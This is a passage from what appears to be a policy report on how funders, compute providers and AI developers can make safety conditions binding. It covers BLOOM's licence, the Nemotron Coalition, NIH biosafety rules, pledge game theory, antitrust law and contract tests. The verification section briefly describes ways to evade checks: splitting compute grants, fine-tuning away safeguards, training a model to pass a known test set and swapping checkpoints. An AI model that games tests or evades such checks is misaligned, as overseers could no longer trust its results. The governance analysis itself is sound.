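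GENCI and IDRIS were to some extent participants as well as suppliers, though. They helped Hugging Face start the project, and their staff may have influenced the rules in discussion. A supplier that argues for a rule as a colleague has less power than one that can make the rule a condition of access, but it may meet less resistance.

The licence is a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. It lets anyone use, change and share BLOOM, except for a list of forbidden uses. These include giving medical advice, spreading false information to harm others, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a new model made from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. This is meant to bind even people who have never dealt with BigScience.

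The licence is a safeguard against misuse, but it put no limit on BigScience itself. The participants did not have to pass any test before they trained or released BLOOM. If the model had turned out to be dangerous, the licence would have forbidden some harmful uses without making them any harder, because a malicious user can download the weights and ignore the terms.

It is also unclear who would enforce the BLOOM licence's terms. BigScience described itself as an open collaboration and was not a legal entity. A copyright holder might sue, but would first have to find the user and might have trouble proving that model weights are copyrightable. No lawsuit over a breach of the licence seems to have become public. The compute provider had nothing left to withhold once the weights were on the internet.

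Like BigCode, the popular image generator Stable Diffusion followed BigScience's example. It came out in August 2022, a month after BLOOM, under an adapted version of BigScience's licence. Large companies with lawyers may have avoided the forbidden uses, but the misuse that a licence prevented is hard to count.

BigScience shows that participants can restrict their own model without pressure from a funder, although this restriction cost no member a product launch.

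### The Nemotron Coalition

NVIDIA convened the Nemotron Coalition, provides its compute and is one of its developers. The coalition's first project is a base model that NVIDIA and Mistral AI, a French developer, are building on NVIDIA's cloud. The other founding members, announced in March 2026, were Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. They are to help mainly after the first long training run.

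The members' commitments are loose. In the founding announcement, NVIDIA wrote that members "may contribute" expertise and listed "expected contributions" for each. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Nemotron models, says this is "not a binding-commitment list". The membership is also uncertain, as the same page counts eight members in the announcement but twelve logos on NVIDIA's website.

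NVIDIA does not appear to have published a charter for the coalition or any binding criteria for releasing its models. The founding announcement includes no safety test that the model must pass before release. NVIDIA (2026) said in a second announcement, on 1 December 2026, that Nemotron 4 Super, the first of the new models, would come out in early 2027. It also introduced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing a model's risks, but presented it as a framework for businesses to use.

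NVIDIA has its own safety procedure, set out in its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which sorts models into risk categories by what they can do, where people will use them and how independently they operate. For instance, a model that recognises objects is fairly low risk when it counts stock in a shop under human supervision, but higher risk when it identifies surgical instruments in a hospital.

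NVIDIA may well apply this procedure to the model it is building with Mistral. But the procedure is company policy, and nothing published makes it a condition for the other members or lets them insist on it. It also fits an open base model poorly, because two of the three criteria depend on how people use the model, which NVIDIA cannot know in advance when anyone can download and adapt the weights.

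NVIDIA can write strict conditions into its licences when it wants to. It shares much of the text used to train its Nemotron models with other developers under a separate data agreement, which *LLM Info* summarises. A developer may use the data only to train its own AI systems and may not pass it on. Either side can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. The developer must then delete every copy within 14 days and certify that it has done so.

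That agreement has most of the parts a safety condition would need: a limit, a right to withdraw and a duty to prove compliance. NVIDIA uses them to protect data, but because it can end the agreement without a reason, it could in principle withdraw the data from a developer that skipped a safety test. The threat would be strongest before training, because deleting the data afterwards does not remove what a model has learned from it. It is not publicly known whether the coalition's members receive their data on these terms.

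NVIDIA has moved towards fewer restrictions on the models themselves. Versions of its Open Model License from 2025 ended a user's rights if the user disabled a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. According to *LLM Info*, NVIDIA now releases its largest Nemotron 3 model and the Nemotron 3.5 models under OpenMDW, a permissive Linux Foundation licence that allows commercial use and places no restrictions on what a model produces. If Nemotron 4 comes out under the same licence, its users will face fewer restrictions than BLOOM users did.

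Only NVIDIA could enforce a condition during training, because it owns the cloud. Mistral might be able to obstruct a release by withdrawing its engineers, or by going to court if it owns part of the model, but its agreement with NVIDIA is not public. The other members have little to withhold once they have handed over their data. This is consistent with Tom's Hardware's suggestion that NVIDIA is building momentum for open models more than sharing authorship with its partners.

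The first Nemotron 4 model has not come out, so it is too early to see much effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that two security companies, ReversingLabs and Veracode, have joined CrowdStrike in the coalition to make the models better at cybersecurity tasks. A release test would matter here because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as the people who repair them. If NVIDIA publishes test results for these skills before the release and explains what result would have delayed it, that will be the first good evidence of a safety requirement in the coalition.

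### The NIH Guidelines

A much older example of a funder setting safety conditions comes from biology. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The guidelines now cover synthetic genetic material too.

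The guidelines have an unusually wide reach. If a university receives any NIH money for this kind of research, all such research it conducts or sponsors must follow them, whoever pays for it. A scientist there cannot avoid the guidelines by moving a risky experiment to a privately funded project.

The guidelines sort experiments by risk. Some are exempt, many need approval from the institution's biosafety committee before they begin, and a few also need approval from NIH. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution. It checks precautions such as the type of laboratory and staff training. The institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH.

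The committees handle daily enforcement, but NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for a project that violates the rules and for other recombinant research at the same institution. It can also require the institution to get prior NIH approval for any or all such projects. One careless laboratory can therefore endanger other laboratories' grants, which gives the whole institution a reason to supervise it.

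NIH has penalised individual researchers. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a treatment with recombinant genes on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. NIH found that he had broken its rules, and he lost some of his grants even though he had treated the patients abroad. The penalty came only after the treatments.

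Routine compliance has been less impressive. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked US committees for their meeting minutes. It reported that many rarely met or would not hand over useful records. The group had a cause to promote, but its survey shows why a funder should not assume that a committee works just because it exists.

A funder of AI development could apply its conditions as widely as the guidelines do. Harbour, the charity in the earlier example, might give its $60 million only if Alder, Birch and Cedar test all their advanced models, including the ones they build alone. A member then couldn't avoid the tests by moving a risky training run out of the shared project. This condition could matter for a group like the Nemotron Coalition, whose members continue to develop their own models.

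The cost of such a condition grows with the recipient's other work, while the grant stays the same. Suppose Alder receives $20 million, a third of Harbour's money, and each eight-week test leaves it $3 million worse off, as before. Ignoring the value of the shared project, Alder would accept a condition covering six models ($18 million) but refuse one covering seven ($21 million). A large company with many models would lose the most by accepting, so the developers a funder most wants to reach are also the most likely to refuse the money.

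A company that takes no NIH money and works alone can choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines, unless another law or contract binds it. Few American universities can refuse NIH's terms, because its funding is hard to replace. Public funders lack this leverage over the largest AI companies, which raise far more from investors and customers. Funding conditions would work better for a consortium of universities such as those in OpenEuroLLM.

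Another difference is that biologists can often classify an experiment's danger beforehand by the organism and genes involved, and a sealed laboratory protects people outside while the work goes on. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so an AI version of the guidelines would need to require a test before release as well as approval before training.

### More scrutiny for more compute

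A public compute provider could also vary its conditions with the size of the request, as Heim and Anderljung advised the British government's compute review in 2022. A team that wanted enough compute for a very large model would have to show how it planned to foresee and prevent the risks.

They reasoned that compute is a rough measure of what a model will be able to do, and is easier to measure than the other inputs. Data quality matters too, for example, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The fund would also have to ration its chips anyway, so it could consider responsible conduct alongside scientific merit.

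Heim and Anderljung also recommended that a compute fund be able to host the models trained with its chips, so that it could watch for misuse and block some requests. A fund that required hosting would keep the control over a finished model that GENCI and CNRS lost when BigScience published BLOOM, but it would give up the openness that BigScience and OpenEuroLLM treat as their main purpose.

The government would have enforced these terms, but the proposal had little effect on the review. The final report acknowledged that AI using large amounts of compute poses new risks, but it gave them only a short paragraph and made no practical recommendation, according to Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. The response repeated the case for tiers and suggested that the largest users of the planned national AI resource should demonstrate responsible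 use or submit their systems to outside review. It also proposed that companies report very large training runs to the government, perhaps voluntarily at first, and that compute providers check who their largest customers are.

EuroHPC already has a version of tiered access, though its tiers do not concern safety. Applicants under the competitive call go through technical and peer review. For the strategic access given to Destination Earth, the Executive Director assessed the request's relevance and sent his conclusions to the Commission. After the Commission agreed that the project was strategic, he assessed the technical side, and the Governing Board endorsed the result. The project received 5% of EuroHPC's time on each of five machines. EuroHPC could add a safety test for its largest projects to an existing procedure.

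OpenEuroLLM's compute grants show how a safety threshold could fail if it applied to each allocation separately. Suppose EuroHPC had required a safety review for every allocation above 5 million GPU hours. The project's 3 million hours on Leonardo and 1.5 million on LUMI would not have needed a review, but its later strategic allocation of 10 million hours would have. If that allocation had been split into four grants of 2.5 million hours, the project could have received all 14.5 million hours without a review. The provider therefore has to add up all the compute a project receives, including time from other centres.

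It also has to choose the right unit. One of Jupiter's chips can do about three times as much work in an hour as one of Leonardo's, so a limit in GPU hours would be strictest for projects on the oldest machines. A limit in operations avoids this but, like MAGIC's limit, would have to fall over time. A project can also be dangerous while using very little compute, for instance if it trains a powerful open model a little further to remove the model's safeguards.

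A refused applicant might also go elsewhere. Public compute is free to the researchers who receive it, and a university consortium would struggle to pay for the same amount commercially. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, OpenEuroLLM's 10 million hours would cost $20 million, roughly as much as the EU's whole cash contribution. The project would probably accept a fairly demanding test to avoid that bill. A company with its own data centres would not apply, because it doesn't need public compute.

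## When does a pledge hold, and may suppliers or rivals make one together?

A consortium's members will design their project to meet the terms of a provider's pledge only if they expect the provider to keep that pledge when a paying customer fails the test.

If Northgate promises to supply compute only to "responsible" projects, it could later argue that almost any customer qualifies. A firmer pledge would set a specific condition, such as supplying no more than 10^25 operations to any project until a named laboratory has published its test results. Outsiders also have to be able to notice a breach. They can check whether the laboratory has published anything, but they probably don't know whose model is running in Northgate's data centre. The pledge would therefore have to include a public list of large training customers or let an auditor see the records.

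For the pledge to hold, Northgate must also lose more than it gains by breaking it. Damage to its reputation may be enough if its other customers care about safety. Northgate could add to the loss by writing the pledge into its contracts, or by depositing money that it forfeits after a breach. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. Consumers rely less directly on a promise about who may rent a cluster, so Northgate would have less to fear from the FTC.

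### Pledging alone or with others

A unilateral pledge applies whatever other companies do. In a matching pledge, a company makes the same promise another company has already made. A threshold pledge takes effect only once enough others have signed. Some treaties work this way. For example, the Paris Agreement on climate change came into force only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined.

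An invented example shows why the difference matters. Northgate and a rival cloud company, Eastmoor, could each earn $10 million by training an untested model. Each expects that the model, whoever trains it, would cost it $8 million in new regulation and lost trust. If both are willing to supply, each has an even chance of getting the contract. Northgate's expected results, in millions of dollars, are:

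| | Eastmoor refuses | Eastmoor is willing |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate refuses | 0 | −8 |
| Northgate is willing | +2 | −3 |

Northgate is better off being willing to supply than refusing, by $2 million if Eastmoor refuses and by $5 million if Eastmoor is willing. The same is true for Eastmoor. Without a pledge, both are therefore willing and each expects to lose $3 million, although neither would lose anything if both refused.

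Northgate will keep a unilateral pledge only if breaking it would cost more than $5 million, and even then the contract still goes ahead, because Eastmoor takes it. If Eastmoor makes the same pledge and keeps it, Northgate would gain only $2 million by breaking its own, so a smaller penalty is enough. But each company now has a reason to abandon its pledge as soon as it suspects the other of cheating.

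Now suppose the two can sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign. If Eastmoor has not signed, Northgate's signature has no effect. If Eastmoor has signed and Northgate does not, both remain willing and Northgate expects to lose $3 million. If Northgate signs too, both refuse and it loses nothing. Signing therefore cannot hurt Northgate, provided both companies keep the pledge. The $2 million temptation returns once the pledge is in force, so the pledge still needs a penalty for breaking it.

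### How many suppliers have to sign

With more suppliers, the signatories to a pledge must also hold a large enough share of the market. Suppose a project needs 100 units of compute, and five suppliers have 40, 30, 20, 20 and 10 units, or 120 in all. The signatories must hold more than 20 units to stop the project, because if they hold exactly 20, the others can still supply the 100 it needs.

If better algorithms then halve the project's needs to 50 units, the signatories must hold more than 70:

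| Units the project needs | Signatories must hold more than | Smallest groups that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | The supplier with 40; the supplier with 30; both suppliers with 20; one supplier with 20 and the supplier with 10 |
| 50 | 70 | The suppliers with 40 and 30 plus any other; the supplier with 40 and both with 20; everyone except the supplier with 40 |

A single large supplier could stop the original project, but stopping the more efficient one takes at least three suppliers. To stop a project, the signatories must together hold more than the total supply minus what the project needs, so new supply also weakens the pledge. If a sixth company enters with 30 units, the signatories need more than 50 units to stop the original project. A project that can take twice as long also needs only half as many chips at any time.

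Having just enough signatories is risky. If only the suppliers with 20 and 10 units have signed, the original project is 10 units short and would pay either of them a lot to defect. If the suppliers with 40 and 30 have signed, either can defect and the project still lacks enough compute. When the project needs only 50 units, the pledge holds after any single defection only if all five suppliers have signed. The organisers could make the pledge take effect only once all five sign, but then the smallest supplier, with a twelfth of the market, could block it.

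### Promises by suppliers

It is unclear whether any funder or compute provider has publicly promised to withhold support from AI projects on safety grounds. Suppliers have endorsed several statements that do not go that far. At a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Amazon and Microsoft promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. The promise covered their own models and did not commit them to refuse compute to a customer who could not keep a model's risks below the same thresholds.

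Executives from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon also attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented in London on 4 December 2026. The principles say that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The National reports no promise to withhold compute, and it would be hard to say what would count as a cloud company breaking a principle this general.

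Biology has a closer precedent. In 2009, several companies that make DNA to order founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers and to refuse dangerous ones. The group estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, but a dangerous order needs so little capacity that the remaining 20% can easily fill it. A project that needs only a small part of the market is in the same position as the 50-unit project, but to a greater degree.

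The promise to screen orders has not been fully reliable either. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 had sent the fragments. The suppliers may have meant to keep their promise but lacked good enough screening.

### What developers have done with their promises

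AI developers have made many more public promises than their suppliers have. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was just over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

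Some of those companies may have protected their weights without publishing how, so a low score does not prove a breach. But nobody outside a company can tell whether it kept its promise, and this weakens the promise even if the company did keep it.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding unilateral pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had a fairly clear trigger, but the company could rewrite it whenever keeping it became too burdensome. The new position resembles Northgate's reasoning when Eastmoor is willing to supply, which is that stopping alone means giving up a great deal and may prevent nothing. A pledge would be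 harder to abandon in this way if its maker could change it only after a year's notice or with an outside body's consent.

Anthropic made another promise in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down until safety research catches up. The company committed, without waiting for others, to embedding independent evaluators in its offices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. This pledge was relatively easy to match because embedding evaluators does not by itself delay a product. It is too early to judge whether either company has fully kept its promise, but an outsider could at least ask each company who its evaluators are and what they are free to publish.

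### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA made a broader promise on 29 September, when their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine, a company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should monitor their capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

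AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, points out that the text uses "should" throughout, with no deadlines and no penalties, and argues that the signatories were already doing all of this. The second complaint may go too far, since having some outside evaluations is not the same as having a permanent auditor who reports to the board. The first is partly out of date. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House then announced several dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

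| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls on how models behave |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make some breaches visible, such as a company having no external auditor on 1 January. The auditor's quality is harder to judge, and the companies seem free to choose their own minimum standards. Nothing in either report obliges a company to delay a model that fails, and NVIDIA's signature doesn't appear to oblige it to refuse chips to a developer that ignores the accord.

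The Paris call for AI safety and security, which the French president's office announced on 9 November, goes a little further on paper. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down their systems when something goes badly wrong. Six governments also signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) lists Microsoft among the companies and notes that the French announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions. Without an agreed trigger for shutdown, each company decides for itself when a failure is serious enough.

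### When a joint promise looks like a cartel

Suppliers could strengthen a joint pledge with a precise rule, inspections and a penalty for defectors. A cartel that fixes prices or limits production needs the same things. Competition law was written largely to stop cartels from working, so a joint pledge may look more suspicious the better it is designed.

In the United States the main law is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, are illegal "per se", so the court does not examine their actual effects. For most others the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the choice between these tests decisive for a pact to slow AI development. If a court saw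 the pact as a bare limit on output, the companies probably could not defend it on safety grounds. A court would view an agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently.

The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to safety arguments against competition. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against a group of lawyers who jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city of Washington raised their fees, even though higher fees might have improved their clients' defence.

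Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a unilateral pledge is much safer. Since the Colgate case of 1919, a company acting alone has generally been free to announce in advance whom it will refuse to supply. Northgate could publish its test and turn away every project that fails it. A monopolist has less freedom, because another section of the Act forbids it to keep its monopoly by excluding rivals.

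A joint refusal to supply, or group boycott, is riskier. In a case decided in 1961, Radiant Burners, which made gas heaters, complained that gas companies would not supply gas for its heaters because a trade association had not given them a seal of approval. It alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, would amount to an antitrust violation. Cloud companies that jointly refused to train a model until it passed a test designed by rival developers could face the same complaint.

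Later courts have been more tolerant of joint standards, especially when the criteria are objective and the procedure is fair. They remain strict when the group controls something competitors need, and a compute pledge works only if the signatories control enough of the compute.

Suppliers can't necessarily avoid the problem by promising separately. In 2000 an appeals court upheld a ruling against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one at a time to limit their sales to discount clubs, each on the understanding that the others would do the same. A funder like Harbour would take a similar risk if it collected promises from Northgate and Eastmoor that were each conditional on the other's. If it attached the same safety condition to each of its own grants instead, there would be no promise between suppliers to challenge.

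### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they seek an injunction and treble damages, three times what the alleged agreement cost them. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. Their complaint contains no leaked emails, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

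Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. OpenAI's policy chief had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The case is far from decided. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October the consumers were still opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to split from the case and arbitrate its part. The consumers will presumably have to show more than public endorsement, since companies often endorse one another's ideas without agreeing to anything. Even so, the suit gives a company a reason to keep quiet when a competitor announces a pledge, which discourages matching pledges.

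### Protection for joint research

Members of a single consortium are in a better position under antitrust law than rivals who share only a promise. If Alder, Birch and Cedar agree not to release their shared model before an outside test, they are setting terms for something they are building together, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason to their agreement.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act supports this view. It requires courts to judge joint research and production ventures by the rule of reason, and joint testing can count as research. If the members notify the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues them over the disclosed activities can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages.

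Holland & Knight describe the protection as only partial. The Act does not legalise anything, and its definition of a joint venture excludes most restrictions on members' other research. An agreement by Alder and Birch to test their shared model would probably qualify. But a slowdown requires each to also hold back the models it builds alone, and an agreement to do that probably would not qualify.

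### European rules

EU law reaches similar results in a different way. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies must prove that it meets all four conditions.

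Two decisions by the European Commission show that whether rivals may make an agreement depends heavily on what they agree to restrict. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient machines, because customers would save on electricity and pollution would fall. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to withhold untested AI models could resemble the washing machine case if the Commission accepted that tested models are better products. An agreement to train less capable models would be closer to the diesel case.

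A large supplier that refuses alone may also need to consider the EU's rules on dominant companies. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission has adopted new guidance on how such companies can break the law by excluding others.

### Is a waiver needed?

According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet with any worried company. In the same article, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argues that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does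 not forbid it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

They are right about a good deal of safety work. In 2014 the DOJ and the FTC stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law, and similar reasoning should cover sharing a newly discovered way of making a model misbehave. That reasoning does not obviously cover an agreement on when to release a model or how much compute to use. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because people use "safety cooperation" to mean very different things. Rivals need no waiver to warn one another about attacks, but they probably need one to agree to stop training.

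Government guidance would help less than a waiver. The DOJ was considering new guidance in September but does not seem to have issued any. It can also review a planned collaboration and tell the companies whether it intends to challenge the plan. Neither guidance nor a review would prevent a private lawsuit like the one in California, although Mondaq notes that a court might find the government's view persuasive. Only Congress can create a new exemption.

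Existing law offers two narrower routes. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give those companies a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies may also lobby jointly for a law. If Northgate and Eastmoor persuaded Congress to require every cloud provider to demand a test, they would get the result of a joint pledge without making one, and no competitor could undercut them.

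Opponents of an antitrust exemption suspect that safety is not the only motive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. AI Central similarly complains that if Congress turned the accord into law, the six signatories would have written rules that suited their existing staff and procedures.

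The cost argument has some merit for consortia, because an audit costing €2 million would be trivial for Google but would take more than 5% of OpenEuroLLM's budget. A rule can reduce this problem by exempting weaker models or paying for the test with public funds. A test may still be necessary, since a small consortium can also release a dangerous model, and a rule that benefits large companies can still prevent harm. The suspicion is more convincing when the companies ask to be allowed to agree on the pace of development, because a slowdown among the leaders could raise their prices and save them money as well as reduce risk.

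### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to create a permanent body to set common standards. Reports about it conflict, partly because the plan has changed. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the body and the US government would back it. At first, developers would voluntarily share their models with it up to 30 days before release. Models could later be required to pass its assessment to enter the US market, though start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year.

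OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By late September the government had dropped out of the plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

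李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, explains the change. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and NVIDIA publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises and accredit auditors. The organisers had not decided whether it would run tests itself or who could join. They did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be among the first it assessed.

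As of 4 December 2026, there seem to be no reports that the Authority has launched or appointed anyone. Signatories to the White House accord are supposed to hire external auditors by 31 December. If the Authority starts in 2027, they will have chosen their auditors before anyone has set accreditation standards.

The Authority could make pledges easier to keep by giving vague promises a definite meaning. Northgate could then promise, on its own, to train only models that meet the Authority's standard, and Eastmoor could independently decide to do the same. Without government supervision, though, the Authority would lack much of what protects FINRA. The New York Stock Exchange was a recognised regulator under federal law, but the Supreme Court still ruled against it in 1963 after it had made its members cut their private telephone connections to an outside broker without giving him a hearing.

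Google's position would be especially delicate because it develops models, rents compute to other developers and is helping to found the Authority. If its cloud business refused a rival's project for failing the Authority's test, the rival could plausibly complain that a competitor had helped write the test and then cut off its compute.

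## How can an outside party check that a requirement was met?

If Northgate's contract says only that "the model must be safe", the members can always claim that it is and Northgate can always claim that it isn't. A condition that an outsider can check has to specify the model, the test, the pass mark, the tester, the deadline and the consequence of failure. Northgate could replace its vague condition with this one, in which Larch is an invented testing laboratory:

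| Part of the clause | What the contract says |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final weights, identified by the file's digital fingerprint |
| Test | 500 requests for help with biological and computer attacks, which the members have not seen, put to the model after Larch has tried to train away its safeguards |
| Threshold | The model gives usable help with at most 10 of the 500 |
| Tester | Larch, which Northgate picked from three laboratories that the members accepted |
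| Deadline | Larch reports to Northgate and the members within eight weeks of the end of training |
| Consequence | No weights from the run leave Northgate's servers until the model passes; the members may retake the test once |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so anyone can check whether the members published the file that Larch tested. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend a similar check to companies that download open models, because tests can show how a model behaves but not which model it is. The clause holds back all weights from the run because members could otherwise publish a checkpoint saved a day before the end of training, which would behave almost identically but have a different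 fingerprint.

Larch keeps its 500 requests private because the members could otherwise train the model to refuse those and nothing else. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards with about a thousand harmful requests, has a private set for the same reason. It also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject, to catch models that score well by refusing too much. Larch tries to remove the model's safeguards because anyone could do the same once the consortium publishes the weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging or compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards, Help Net Security reports.

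A model can land on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. One that would help with 3% of all such requests still has an 11% chance of passing on a sample of 500. Three attempts on fresh requests would raise its chance of passing at least once to 31%, which is why the clause limits retakes. A model that would help with only 1% has about a 1% chance of failing.

Passing the test would still not prove that the model is safe. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions that reach much beyond the settings of the test. Northgate gets an answer to one narrow question and has to judge whether that is the right question to ask.

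### What the compute provider can see

Northgate can check part of this without asking anybody. Heim and colleagues distinguish four roles for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects the weights and data on its machines from theft, which here includes keeping the final file in place until the test is over. As a record keeper, it keeps records of who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their workloads match what they reported. As an enforcer, it restricts access for customers who break the rules, for example by suspending their contracts.

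Compute providers have been compared to banks, which governments require to know their customers and report suspicious payments. A private contract can use the same records.

Billing data alone gives a good estimate of the size of a training run. Suppose the members rent 4,000 chips for 120 days, or 11.5 million chip hours, and each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of that, so the total is between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Northgate could tell from the bill that the model had probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25, even if the members denied it.

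Hardware data helps show what kind of work the chips are doing. A long pretraining run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange data. A service answering users tends to be busier by day than by night and sends its results out of the data center. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving users, because the model generates huge numbers of answers while it learns.

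None of this shows whether the model is safe, because a careful consortium and a reckless one could have identical bills. Northgate could not even tell from the bill whether anyone had run the test. If the model has 100 billion parameters and its answers average 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), answering 500 requests takes about 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the training run. Heim and colleagues likewise concluded that a provider would need access to a customer's code and data to verify whether the customer had run a particular evaluation.

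A provider also sees only its own machines. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. Each provider in such a project could honestly report a run below the threshold, even if the whole run exceeded it.

More recently, researchers have looked for checks that do not depend on one provider's records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches that states could combine. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or still need testing against determined opponents. For now, Northgate needs somebody to examine the model itself.

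### Who should do the checking?

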